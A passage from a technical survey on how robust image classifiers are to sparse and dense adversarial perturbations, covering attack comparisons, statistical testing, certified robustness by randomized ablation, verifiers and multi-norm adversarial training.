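The limited-length model's accuracy on clean images is 19 points higher, but the two models are level in robust accuracy at k = 10, and the limited-sum model is ahead at larger budgets. Attacks succeed much less often against the limited-sum model at all three budgets. Robust accuracy is the better comparison for a developer who wants as many correct answers as possible, and attack success rate is better for one who wants to know how much an attacker can change.

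Some crossings are caused by the attacks rather than the models. Zhong and Liu also tested two networks of the same design from another research group, one trained against dense L-infinity attacks and the other against L2 attacks. The L2 network had slightly higher robust accuracy at k = 15 (13.8% against 13.0%) but lower at k = 20 (4.9% against 6.7%). With 10,000 test images, a gap of 1.8 points is too large to be chance. But when *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* added GRS to sAA on 2,000 images, the two networks were nearly level at k = 20, with 3.9% and 4.2%. sAA alone had missed more adversarial changes on the L-infinity network, which made that network look better at k = 20.

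The ranking of attacks can change with the budget. On an undefended ImageNet model with k = 20, Sparse-RS left 20.0% of images correctly classified and projected sPGD left 23.9%. With k = 100, Sparse-RS left 1.7% and projected sPGD left 0.3%. Zhong and Liu saw a similar pattern on a CIFAR-10 model trained against dense attacks. They explain that a small budget leaves fewer combinations of pixels to search, which suits random search. Choosing the strongest attack at one budget and using only that attack at the others can therefore distort the curve, so it is better to run every attack at every budget.

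### What a single number leaves out

The median breaking budget depends only on where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose every image on one model breaks after ten pixels are changed, while on another model 45% of the images break after one change, 10% after ten and 45% after fifty. Both medians are 10, but an attacker who can change only one pixel breaks no images on the first model and 45% on the second. If some images survive every test, the tester can't compute the average breaking budget without guessing how many changes would break them.

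Robust accuracy at a single budget can be just as misleading. At k = 30, the L-infinity model's accuracy under sAA is below 1%, which makes it look as weak as an undefended network. At k = 5, however, it classifies 44.3% of the images correctly, compared with 5.7% for the undefended network.

Even the full curve doesn't measure how many adversarial inputs exist, because an image counts as broken at k whether one combination of changes works or billions do. For example, the simplified image model from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has 1,024 pixels, and an attack succeeds once it has changed 10 useful ones. With 50 useful pixels, there are about 10 billion winning sets of 10. If a defence cut the number of useful pixels to 12, only 66 winning sets would be left, but the breaking budget would still be 10 and the true curve would not change.

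The measured curve might move because the remaining sets are harder to find. Under the paper's formula for swapping one random pixel at a time with k = 20, the expected search rises from about 300 steps to about 2,300. An attack that stops after 1,000 steps would usually fail, so the defence would appear to have raised the breaking budget, even though an attack with 10,000 steps would usually succeed. A gap between the success rates of short and long attacks can therefore mean that adversarial inputs have become rarer. That helps against random damage or attackers with few attempts, but not against an attacker who can keep searching.

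### Sampling error and paired tests

Another sample of test images would give a slightly different curve. If the model still classifies a share p of n test images correctly under attack, the 95% margin of error for that share is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 50%, this is 4.4 points with 500 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 2.2 with 2,000. Success rates have slightly larger margins because they leave out the images that the model got wrong before the attack. The sAT model initially classifies only about 845 of 1,000 test images correctly, so the margin for a success rate near 50% is 3.4 points.

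The margin of error shrinks near 0% and 100%, where the formula eventually stops working. If none of 1,000 images survives, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a true survival rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible. A reported robust accuracy of 0.0% on a small sample therefore doesn't mean that every image is breakable.

Testing the same images at every budget makes the shape of the curve more reliable than its height. If the sample contains many easily broken images, the success rate will probably be too high at every k, but the rise from one budget to the next will be less affected. Random choices inside the attack add a smaller error. On CIFAR-10, results from the earlier version of GRS had a standard deviation of at most 0.55 points over three random seeds. These margins don't include adversarial changes that the attack misses. Using 10,000 images instead of 1,000 would have given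 a more precise estimate of how rarely sPGD breaks sAT, but no more information about whether the model is robust.

Two attacks on the same images can be compared much more precisely than their separate margins suggest. The exact McNemar test uses only the images that one attack breaks and the other doesn't. On sAT at k = 5, the earlier version of GRS left 71.2% of the images correctly classified and sAA left 72.9%. This 1.7-point difference is well inside the 3-point margin, but 24 images broke only under GRS and 7 only under sAA. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these 31 images would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 7 would then happen about 0.3% of the time, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

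The same gap can be significant on one model and not on another. At k = 15 the earlier version of GRS was 1.3 points stronger than sAA on both sAT and the L-infinity model. On the L-infinity model, GRS alone succeeded on 25 images and sAA alone on 12, a difference that is just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047). On sAT the attacks disagreed on more images, 36 to 23 in favor of GRS, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.12).

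The result at p = 0.047 still deserves caution because the sweep covered 14 combinations of model and budget. Even if the attacks had been equally strong on all of them, at least one comparison would probably have come close to significance by chance. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the most important budget before running the attacks.

Paired tests also work for comparing two models on the same images. On 1,000 images at k = 30, sAA left 0.7% correctly classified on the L-infinity model and 0.0% on a model trained against L2-bounded perturbations. If both runs used the same images, seven were correctly classified only by the L-infinity model and none only by the L2 model. A split this uneven would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. Adding the earlier version of GRS to the attack causes the L-infinity model to misclassify four of those seven images. The remaining split of 3 to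 0 is not significant, so the L-infinity model's apparent advantage at that budget may not be real.

### Certificates from randomized ablation

Certified accuracy at k is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack with budget k. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound for the same model, inputs and budget.

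Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, built a classifier that comes with such proofs. It works as follows for an image of d pixels:

1. Train an ordinary network on images in which only r randomly chosen pixels remain. A special code marks the others as missing, so the network can tell a missing pixel from a black one.
2. To classify an image, draw thousands of random sets of r pixels, let the network classify the image from each set alone, and return the class with the most votes.
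3. Suppose an attacker changes k pixels. If a random set contains none of them, the network sees exactly what it would have seen before the attack, and its vote stays the same.
4. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the share of sets that contain at least one changed pixel is Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r). The attack can change no more than this share of the votes.
5. If the winning class has a vote share p, and p − Δ is above one half, that class still wins after any change to k pixels.

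The fraction in step 4 is easier to calculate as a product of k factors. If a random set keeps r = 75 of the d = 1,024 pixels, it misses one changed pixel with probability 949/1,024, or 92.7%. It misses two changed pixels with probability (949/1,024) × (948/1,023), and so on. The table gives the vote share that the winning class needs.

| Changed pixels k | Votes the attack can affect (Δ) | Vote share needed |
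|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | above 57.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | above 70.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | above 81.7% |
| 7 | 41.4% | above 91.4% |
| 9 | 49.7% | above 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | impossible |

An image whose winning class has 92% of the votes is thus safe against any change to 7 pixels. No image can be certified for 10 pixels, because the winning class would need more than 100% of the votes. Keeping fewer pixels raises the maximum number that can be certified, which is 13 when 50 pixels are kept.

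The network is also less accurate when it receives fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi measured a clean accuracy of 85.2% with 150 pixels kept, 78.3% with 75 and 68.4% with 25, compared with 93.0% for the same type of network without ablation. The median certificates were 4, 7 and 6 pixels, respectively. Keeping 50 pixels also gave a median of 7, but clean accuracy was only 74.2%.

A computer can't try every possible set of 75 pixels, so Levine and Feizi estimated the vote share from 10,000 random sets and used a cautious lower estimate. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence and takes more than 10,000 runs of the network.

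### Tighter and faster certificates

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that the ablation certificate can't be improved for a classifier's top answer without using more information about the underlying network. They still raised certified accuracy, from 61.0% to 63.6% at k = 5 on CIFAR-10, by estimating the vote shares of all classes together. Levine and Feizi had counted every vote outside the winning class as a vote for one rival, which is too pessimistic when those votes are split among several classes.

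The next table shows their certified accuracies on 500 images from each dataset. For each image, they drew 100,000 random sets of pixels to keep, with 50 pixels per set on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 of 50,176 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 60.8% |

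The ImageNet curve is so flat because the 1,000 pixels kept from 50,176 rarely include any of the five changed ones. In Levine and Feizi's results with the same setting, half of all ImageNet test images had a correct certificate for at least 16 pixels. Among the 61% that the classifier got right, the median was 33 pixels, and the formula cannot certify more than 34. Many certificates are therefore close to the maximum, and certified accuracy must fall to zero at k = 35 however robust the classifier is. With 500 pixels kept, the median was 0 over all images but 63 over the correctly classified ones, so a median certificate means little unless readers know which images it covers.

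Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, replaced random sets with a fixed division of the image. They split the pixels into groups that don't overlap and trained a separate small model on each, so a changed pixel can affect only one model's vote. If 61 of 100 models vote "cat", 30 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other classes, "cat" leads by 31. Each changed pixel can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which cuts the lead by two, so "cat" still wins after any 15 changes.

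This certificate needs no random sampling and holds with certainty. It also covers an attacker who changes the same pixels in the training images. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a median certificate of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for randomized ablation, and say that certification is up to 3,000 times faster.

### Checking an ordinary network exactly

Ablation and voting certify only classifiers built for the purpose. A verifier instead tries to prove that an ordinary network gives the same answer after every allowed change. For a 28 × 28 image and k = 5, there are about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set can take any value.

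Verifiers check many of these sets at once. If a proof shows that a network's answer stays the same however the pixels in a large group change, it also covers every smaller set inside that group. For example, the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} together contain all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so three proofs can replace six. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) chooses among many such coverings by predicting how large their groups will be, which saves the time and memory needed to construct every covering.

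*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with linear bounds. Its verifier calculates a linear function that never exceeds the true margin between the correct class and a rival. Each pixel contributes separately to a linear function, so the most that changing k pixels can lower it is the sum of the k largest single-pixel decreases. If the function stays above zero after this decrease for every rival, the image is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by fixing one pixel as changed, and calculates a tighter linear function for each. If a case with k fixed pixels is still undecided, an exact solver either proves it safe or finds an adversarial image.

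With enough time, such a verifier could find the exact breaking budget of every image, and so the true success-rate curve. In tests on 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks at k = 5, in 75 seconds on average. For convolutional networks they verified 85.9%, in 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier reached 42.5% for fully connected networks and 61.4% for convolutional ones. Larger budgets are much harder because the number of pixel sets grows quickly. A CIFAR-10 image has about 9 × 10^12 sets of 5 pixels and 5 × 10^41 sets of 20.

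### The gap between certificates and attacks

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack shows how much remains unknown about a model's robustness. Levine and Feizi measured both on an MNIST classifier that keeps 45 of 784 pixels. Its median certificate was 8 pixels, while a black-box attack needed a median of 31 changes to break it or make it abstain. The true median lies between the two. The certification formula can't certify more than 11 pixels at this setting, so most of the gap would remain even if every vote were unanimous. The attack may also account for some of the gap, since a stronger one might need fewer changes.

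A certificate for one model can also show that it is more robust than another. On CIFAR-10 at k = 5, Jia and colleagues' ablation classifier has a certified accuracy of 63.6%, while the L-infinity model has an accuracy of 44.3% under sAA. The first figure is a lower limit on robust accuracy and the second is an upper limit, and the 19-point gap is far larger than the sampling error. The ablation classifier is therefore more robust at that budget, and no future attack can reverse the ranking.

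The comparison with sAT remains open. sAT's robust accuracy at k = 5 is 70.5% under sAA and the earlier version of GRS combined. This is above 63.6%, but a stronger attack could reduce it to less than that. The ablation classifier has no certificates at k = 20, because with 50 pixels kept it can certify robustness only up to k = 13. Attacks on both classifiers could suggest which is more robust at k = 20, but the existing certificates can't prove it.

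## Comparing the results with dense L-infinity attacks

Most robustness tests use dense attacks, so developers often have only a dense result for a model. That result poorly predicts how the model will perform against a sparse attack. On CIFAR-10, four networks trained against dense attacks classify only 5% to 7% of test images correctly when an attacker can change 20 pixels.

### What each attacker can do to a CIFAR-10 image

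A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, scaled here from 0 to 1. The table compares a common dense budget with a common sparse one.

| | Dense, ε = 8/255 | Sparse, k = 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Values that can change | 3,072 | 60 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.031 | 1 |
| Largest sum of all changes | 96.4 | 60 |
| Largest straight-line length | √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74 | √60 × 1 = 7.75 |

The sparse attacker can move the image more than four times as far in L2 distance as the dense attacker can, even though the dense attacker can make the larger total change. L2 distance depends on the squares of the changes, so one change of 1 counts as much as about 1,000 changes of 8/255.

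As in the nine-pixel example, each attacker can make changes that the other cannot. The changes that both can make alter at most 20 pixels, by at most 8/255 each, and have a length of at most 0.24.

Enlarging one attack's budget until it allows every change the other can make doesn't give a useful test. A dense attack would need ε = 1, although ε = 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a sparse attack would need a budget of all 1,024 pixels.

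### A linear classifier under both attacks

A linear classifier compares a score, the weighted sum of its inputs, with a threshold. Changing value i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢ·δᵢ. The dense attacker moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, so the score falls by

ε × (sum of the absolute weights).

The sparse attacker changes the k values with the largest absolute weights. If each can move by up to c, the score falls by

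c × (sum of the k largest absolute weights).

Suppose classifier A has 100 weights of 0.01 and classifier B has 10 weights of 0.1. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1 in both.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Sparse attack, k = 5, changes up to 1 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

Dense attacks affect classifiers A and B equally, but the sparse attack does ten times as much damage to B as to A. If an input's score is 0.25 above the threshold, a dense attacker needs an ε just above 0.25 to push it below the threshold for either classifier, while a sparse attacker needs 26 changes for A and 3 for B.

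By the same formulas, a dense result only loosely limits a sparse one. A 20-pixel attack on a linear CIFAR-10 classifier changes up to 60 of the 3,072 input values. The 60 largest absolute weights make up at least 60/3,072 of the sum of all absolute weights and at most all of it. If every value can move by 1, the attack therefore does between 0.62 and 31.9 times as much damage as a dense attack with ε = 8/255. The ratio depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights.

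Dense training does not encourage a linear classifier to spread its weights across inputs, because it lowers the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for A and B. Statisticians penalise this sum, a method called the lasso, to make a model rely on fewer inputs. Sparse training instead lowers the sum of the k largest absolute weights, which favours A because its weights are more evenly spread.

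For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. The example therefore suggests that a network could do well under dense attacks while depending heavily on a few pixels. It doesn't prove that trained networks do this, because a network's gradient differs between images and can change completely as a single pixel goes from black to white. Dense training may also help against sparse attacks, since reducing the sum of the gradient's entries can reduce the largest ones too.

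A non-linear model can be robust to dense L-infinity attacks without being robust to sparse ones. Suppose every pixel in the images is pure black or pure white, and a classifier rounds each value to 0 or 1 before using it. No dense attack with ε below 0.5 can change its answer, but the rounding doesn't weaken a sparse attacker.

### Robust accuracy by training attack

Zhong and Liu ran sAA, the standard combination of sparse attacks, on CIFAR-10 networks trained against several kinds of attack. The L2 networks were trained to resist changes with a straight-line length of up to 0.5, and the L1 networks were trained to resist changes whose sizes add up to at most 12. The last column adds GRS, the gradient-guided random search from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, on samples of 1,000 or 2,000 images. That paper did not test the L1 networks.

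| Training | Largest change to one value | Clean accuracy | sAA, k = 10 | sAA, k = 20 | sAA and GRS, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | – |
| L-infinity, 4 networks | 0.03 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% | 2.6–4.2% |
| L2, 4 networks | 0.5 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% | 3.9–11.1% |
| L1, 2 networks | 1 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% | – |
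| sAT | 1 | 84.5% | 57.4% | 36.2% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 1 | 89.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% | 56.3% |

The clean accuracies for sAT and sTRADES come from the networks tested at k = 20. The networks tested at k = 10 appear to be separate.

Networks trained on larger maximum changes tend to be more robust to sparse attacks. According to Zhong and Liu, the L1 networks are more robust than the other densely trained ones because L1 attacks tend to be fairly sparse. The size of the largest change can't fully explain robustness, though, since the L1 networks and the sparse-trained ones were all trained on changes of up to 1.

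The networks also differ in size and training data, so it helps to compare pairs from the same research group. One group trained two wide networks of the same design, both with generated images. At k = 10, the L-infinity version classified 22.6% of images correctly and the L2 version 43.1%. At k = 20, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 5.9% and 10.2%. Another group's pair scored 25.0% with L-infinity training and 30.6% with L2 training at k = 10. L2 training therefore helped in both pairs at k = 10, by 20.5 percentage points in the first and 5.6 in the second.

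### How much L-infinity training helps against sparse attacks

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training helps against sparse attacks at small budgets. At k = 10, it raises robust accuracy from 0.5% to over 22%, but most of this gain is gone by k = 20. The ordinary network misclassifies a typical image after fewer than three pixels are changed, and the L-infinity network does so after about five. Croce and Hein's 2019 conclusion that L-infinity training does not help against sparse attacks is therefore too strong for this dataset.

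Croce and Hein's MNIST results support their conclusion much better. They attacked 500 digits with four sparse attacks at k = 15. The lowest accuracy under any one attack was 3.6% for an ordinary network, 0.0% for an L-infinity network, 34.0% for an L2 network and 39.8% for a network trained with PGD0, the early sparse attack. Most pixels in these digits are close to pure black or white, so a network can resist small changes by learning something like the rounding in the example above, which would leave it vulnerable to pixels flipped fully between black and white.

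The MNIST test also shows that a weak attack can reverse which network appears more robust. Under PGD0 alone, the L-infinity network classified 60.0% of digits correctly and the ordinary network 3.6%, but the black-box attack CornerSearch reduced the L-infinity network's accuracy to 0%.

### Architecture matters more on ImageNet

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested five ImageNet models on 1,000 images. The table gives their robust accuracy, counting an image as broken if either sAA or GRS breaks it.

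| Model | Training | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50, first version | L-infinity | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, second version | L-infinity | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

At k = 20, the two L-infinity versions of ResNet-50 are within sampling error of the ordinary one, but they do slightly better at larger budgets. XCiT-S12, an image transformer, has about two and a half times the robust accuracy of the best ResNet at k = 20, and about four times at k = 50.

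Clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 766 of 1,000 other ImageNet images correctly and an L-infinity-trained XCiT-S12 classified 731 correctly. If we use those counts as clean accuracies, the attack success rate at k = 20 is roughly 80% for the ResNet-50 and 41% for the XCiT-S12.

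It is unclear how much of this comes from the transformer design, because the test did not include an ordinarily trained XCiT-S12 and the L-infinity models come from different groups with different training methods. On CIFAR-10 at k = 20, an L-infinity version of XCiT-S12 also did better than the four L-infinity networks in the previous table, but only by a few points, with a robust accuracy of 7.4%.

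### Sparse-trained models under dense attack

The reverse test would run a dense attack on a model trained against sparse attacks. The papers that introduced sAT and sTRADES and those that later tested them do not appear to report this test, so the models' robustness to dense attacks is an open question.

Robustness to sparse attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to dense ones. The earlier classifier, for example, calls an image "bright" if its 1,024 pixels average above 0.5. Changing 20 pixels shifts the average by at most 0.020, while a dense attack with ε = 8/255 can shift it by 0.031. The dense attack can therefore change the label of an image with an average of 0.525, but no 20-pixel attack can.

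A network could also resist scattered changes by smoothing them away. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. If a dense attacker darkens a whole region by 8/255, the medians in it fall by the same amount, so the filter offers no protection. sTRADES does much worse against compact patches than against scattered pixels, as one would expect if it had learned something similar.

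The closest evidence comes from Croce and Hein, who also tested an attack between the two extremes. It could change 100 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about a tenth of the total, but only brighten or darken each one slightly, by an amount that depended on the local contrast. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 images under the strongest attack of each kind.

| Training | 10 pixels, any change | 100 pixels, small changes |
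|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| L-infinity | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| L2 | 13.8% | 53.2% |
| Sparse, with PGD0 | 46.0% | 34.6% |

The sparse-trained network is much more robust than the others when the attacker makes a few large changes. When the changes are small and numerous, it is much less robust than the L-infinity and L2 networks and only 7 points better than the ordinary one. A fully dense attack might widen that gap. But this network was trained with PGD0, and networks trained with the much stronger sPGD might behave differently.

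A tester could run the missing experiment with little compute by applying AutoAttack, the standard combination of dense attacks, to sAT and sTRADES at several values of ε from 1/255 to 8/255. AutoAttack includes a black-box random search, which doesn't use gradients. This matters because sparse training has made the gradients of both models misleading for large changes, and nobody has shown whether they are also misleading for small ones.

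### Comparing a curve over ε with a curve over k

The sparse budget k counts the pixels an attack can change, while ε limits the size of each change, so there is no fixed conversion between them. On CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. Changing one pixel by the full range in all three channels gives an L2 norm of 1.73, so ε = 8/255 corresponds to about k = 1 by this measure. If the budgets are matched by the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm), it corresponds to about k = 32. When a chart puts both budgets on one axis, which curve looks steeper depends on the scale chosen.

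A better approach is to match budgets by their effect. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) chose, for each model and dataset, the budget in each norm that reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value. This suits their purpose of comparing the shapes of perturbations across many norms. It can't show which model is more robust, because every model loses the same fraction of its accuracy.

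To compare models, the tester should set the scale on one fixed reference model instead:

1. Choose an ordinarily trained model as the reference, and use the same test images for every model and both kinds of attack.
2. Run strong attacks of each kind, such as AutoAttack for the dense curve and sAA with GRS for the sparse one. Extend both sweeps until nearly every image breaks.
3. Plot robust accuracy in two panels with the same vertical axis.
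4. Find each model's median breaking budget in each panel and divide it by the reference model's.

The sparse medians from the CIFAR-10 sweep give the L-infinity network a score above 1.6 (about 5 pixels against fewer than 3) and sAT a score above 5 (about 16 against fewer than 3). A dense score of 5 would mean that the typical image needs five times the reference model's ε. The two scores measure different kinds of robustness, so adding or averaging them would have no clear meaning, but they do show whether a defence improves both or only one.

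The two budgets can also form the axes of a grid, where each point is an attack that changes at most k pixels by at most ε each. The sparse attacks in this comparison lie on the edge where ε = 1, and the dense ones on the edge where k covers the whole image. Zhong and Liu's attacks with a circle of 208 pixels, which weakened as the limit on each value tightened, are a few points inside such a grid. A full grid would show where the ranking of two models changes, but it would take many more attack runs than two curves.

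### L1 attacks between sparse and dense

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. With a budget of 12, the attacker can replace four CIFAR-10 pixels completely, because that changes 12 values by at most 1 each. The attacker can instead change all 3,072 values by almost 1/255 each. An L1 attack can therefore be sparse, dense or anything in between.

An L1 budget doesn't require an attack to be sparse, although people often treat L1 attacks that way. Zhong and Liu cite earlier results in which a version of AutoAttack for L1 budgets fooled models by making widely spread changes. SLIDE, an older and sparser L1 attack, could not find those changes.

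Shirian and colleagues measured how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They fixed the total budget and capped the change to each value at limits from 64/255 down to 2/255. The cap applied during the attack's search, so the attack could move the rest of its budget to other values. In all 18 tests on ordinary models, attacks kept at least 95% of their success rate with a cap of 32/255 or lower. For example, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a total budget of 4, a cap of 16/255 lowered the success rate of APGD-L1, a gradient attack, from 96.0% to 92.7%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a total budget of 20, a cap of 4/255 lowered it from 89.0% to 85.0%.

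An L1 attacker can fool ordinary models with changes as small as a dense attacker's, so high success under an L1 attack is weak evidence that changing a few pixels is enough to fool the model.

The results were different on two XCiT-S12 models with L-infinity training, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, where APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This may be because L-infinity training removes much of the weakness to small changes, so the attack has to rely on large ones. The results for SLIDE are less clear. It kept 95% of its success under a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, but on ImageNet it succeeded on only 6.0% of the images even without a cap, compared with 20.8% for APGD-L1.

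Duhme and colleagues studied how adversarial training affects the share of pixels that L1 attacks change. They trained nine architectures on four datasets, attacking three quarters of the images in each batch. For each attacked image, they chose a random norm between L1 and L2. After this training, successful L1 attacks changed a larger share of the pixels, and on some transformers they changed almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works especially well against sparse attacks.

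Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion. They raised the attack's budget on each model until accuracy fell to a third, so more robust models were attacked with larger budgets. A larger L1 budget allows more total change, and the attack can change more pixels for that reason alone. The result also depends on the search method, since an algorithm for a norm very close to L1 produced sparser changes than APGD-L1 on most models. An attack limited to k pixels, run before and after training, would test the claim directly.

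### Training against several norms at once

Training against one norm protects poorly against others, so developers have tried training against several. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared ten published models under L-infinity attacks alone and under attacks in several norms. On average, accuracy was 23.5 points lower under a model's worst norm than under L-infinity. For L-infinity-trained models, the worst norm was consistently L1.

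Tramèr and Boneh describe two basic methods in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Both attack each image under every norm. The first trains on only the most damaging result, while the second trains on all the results and averages their losses. With three norms and ten attack steps each, a batch takes 30 forward and backward passes for the attacks, plus one to three for the weight update. Training against one norm takes 11 passes, so either method takes about three times as much computation.

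Training takes less compute if one norm is drawn at random for each batch. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) does this on ImageNet with the L-infinity and L1 norms. Each batch then takes no more compute than it would in training against the drawn norm alone, but the model trains on each kind of attack in only about half of the batches.

Researchers usually judge these models by union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every tested attack. *S2O* (2026), which adds a regularisation method to multi-norm training, points out that this can't exceed the accuracy under the hardest single norm. *Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies. If those were 40% and 70%, the average would be 55%, while the true union accuracy could be at most 40%.

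Recent gains in union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks are modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each input, reaches 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100. MSD, an older method that chooses among the norms at each attack step, reaches 15.2% and 35.8%.

Training against several norms can also reduce protection against each one. Shirian and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same type with L1 attacks limited to a total change of 4. An L1-trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.1%, and the attacks succeeded on 8% to 9% of the images it classified correctly. A network trained with MSD against all three norms had a clean accuracy of 81.7%, and the attacks succeeded on 12% to 13% of the images it classified correctly. The two networks come from different research groups, so the training norms may not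 explain the whole difference.

These union accuracies don't include the sparse budget. L1 training is a partial substitute, but the two L1 networks in Zhong and Liu's test still lost more than three quarters of their correct answers at k = 20. A developer who expects both kinds of attacker could add sPGD to the attacks drawn at random for each batch. This would add little computation per batch if sPGD runs for about as many steps as the other attacks. The developer would then need to test each budget separately to find out whether one network can keep most of the robustness of sTRADES while also resisting dense attacks.
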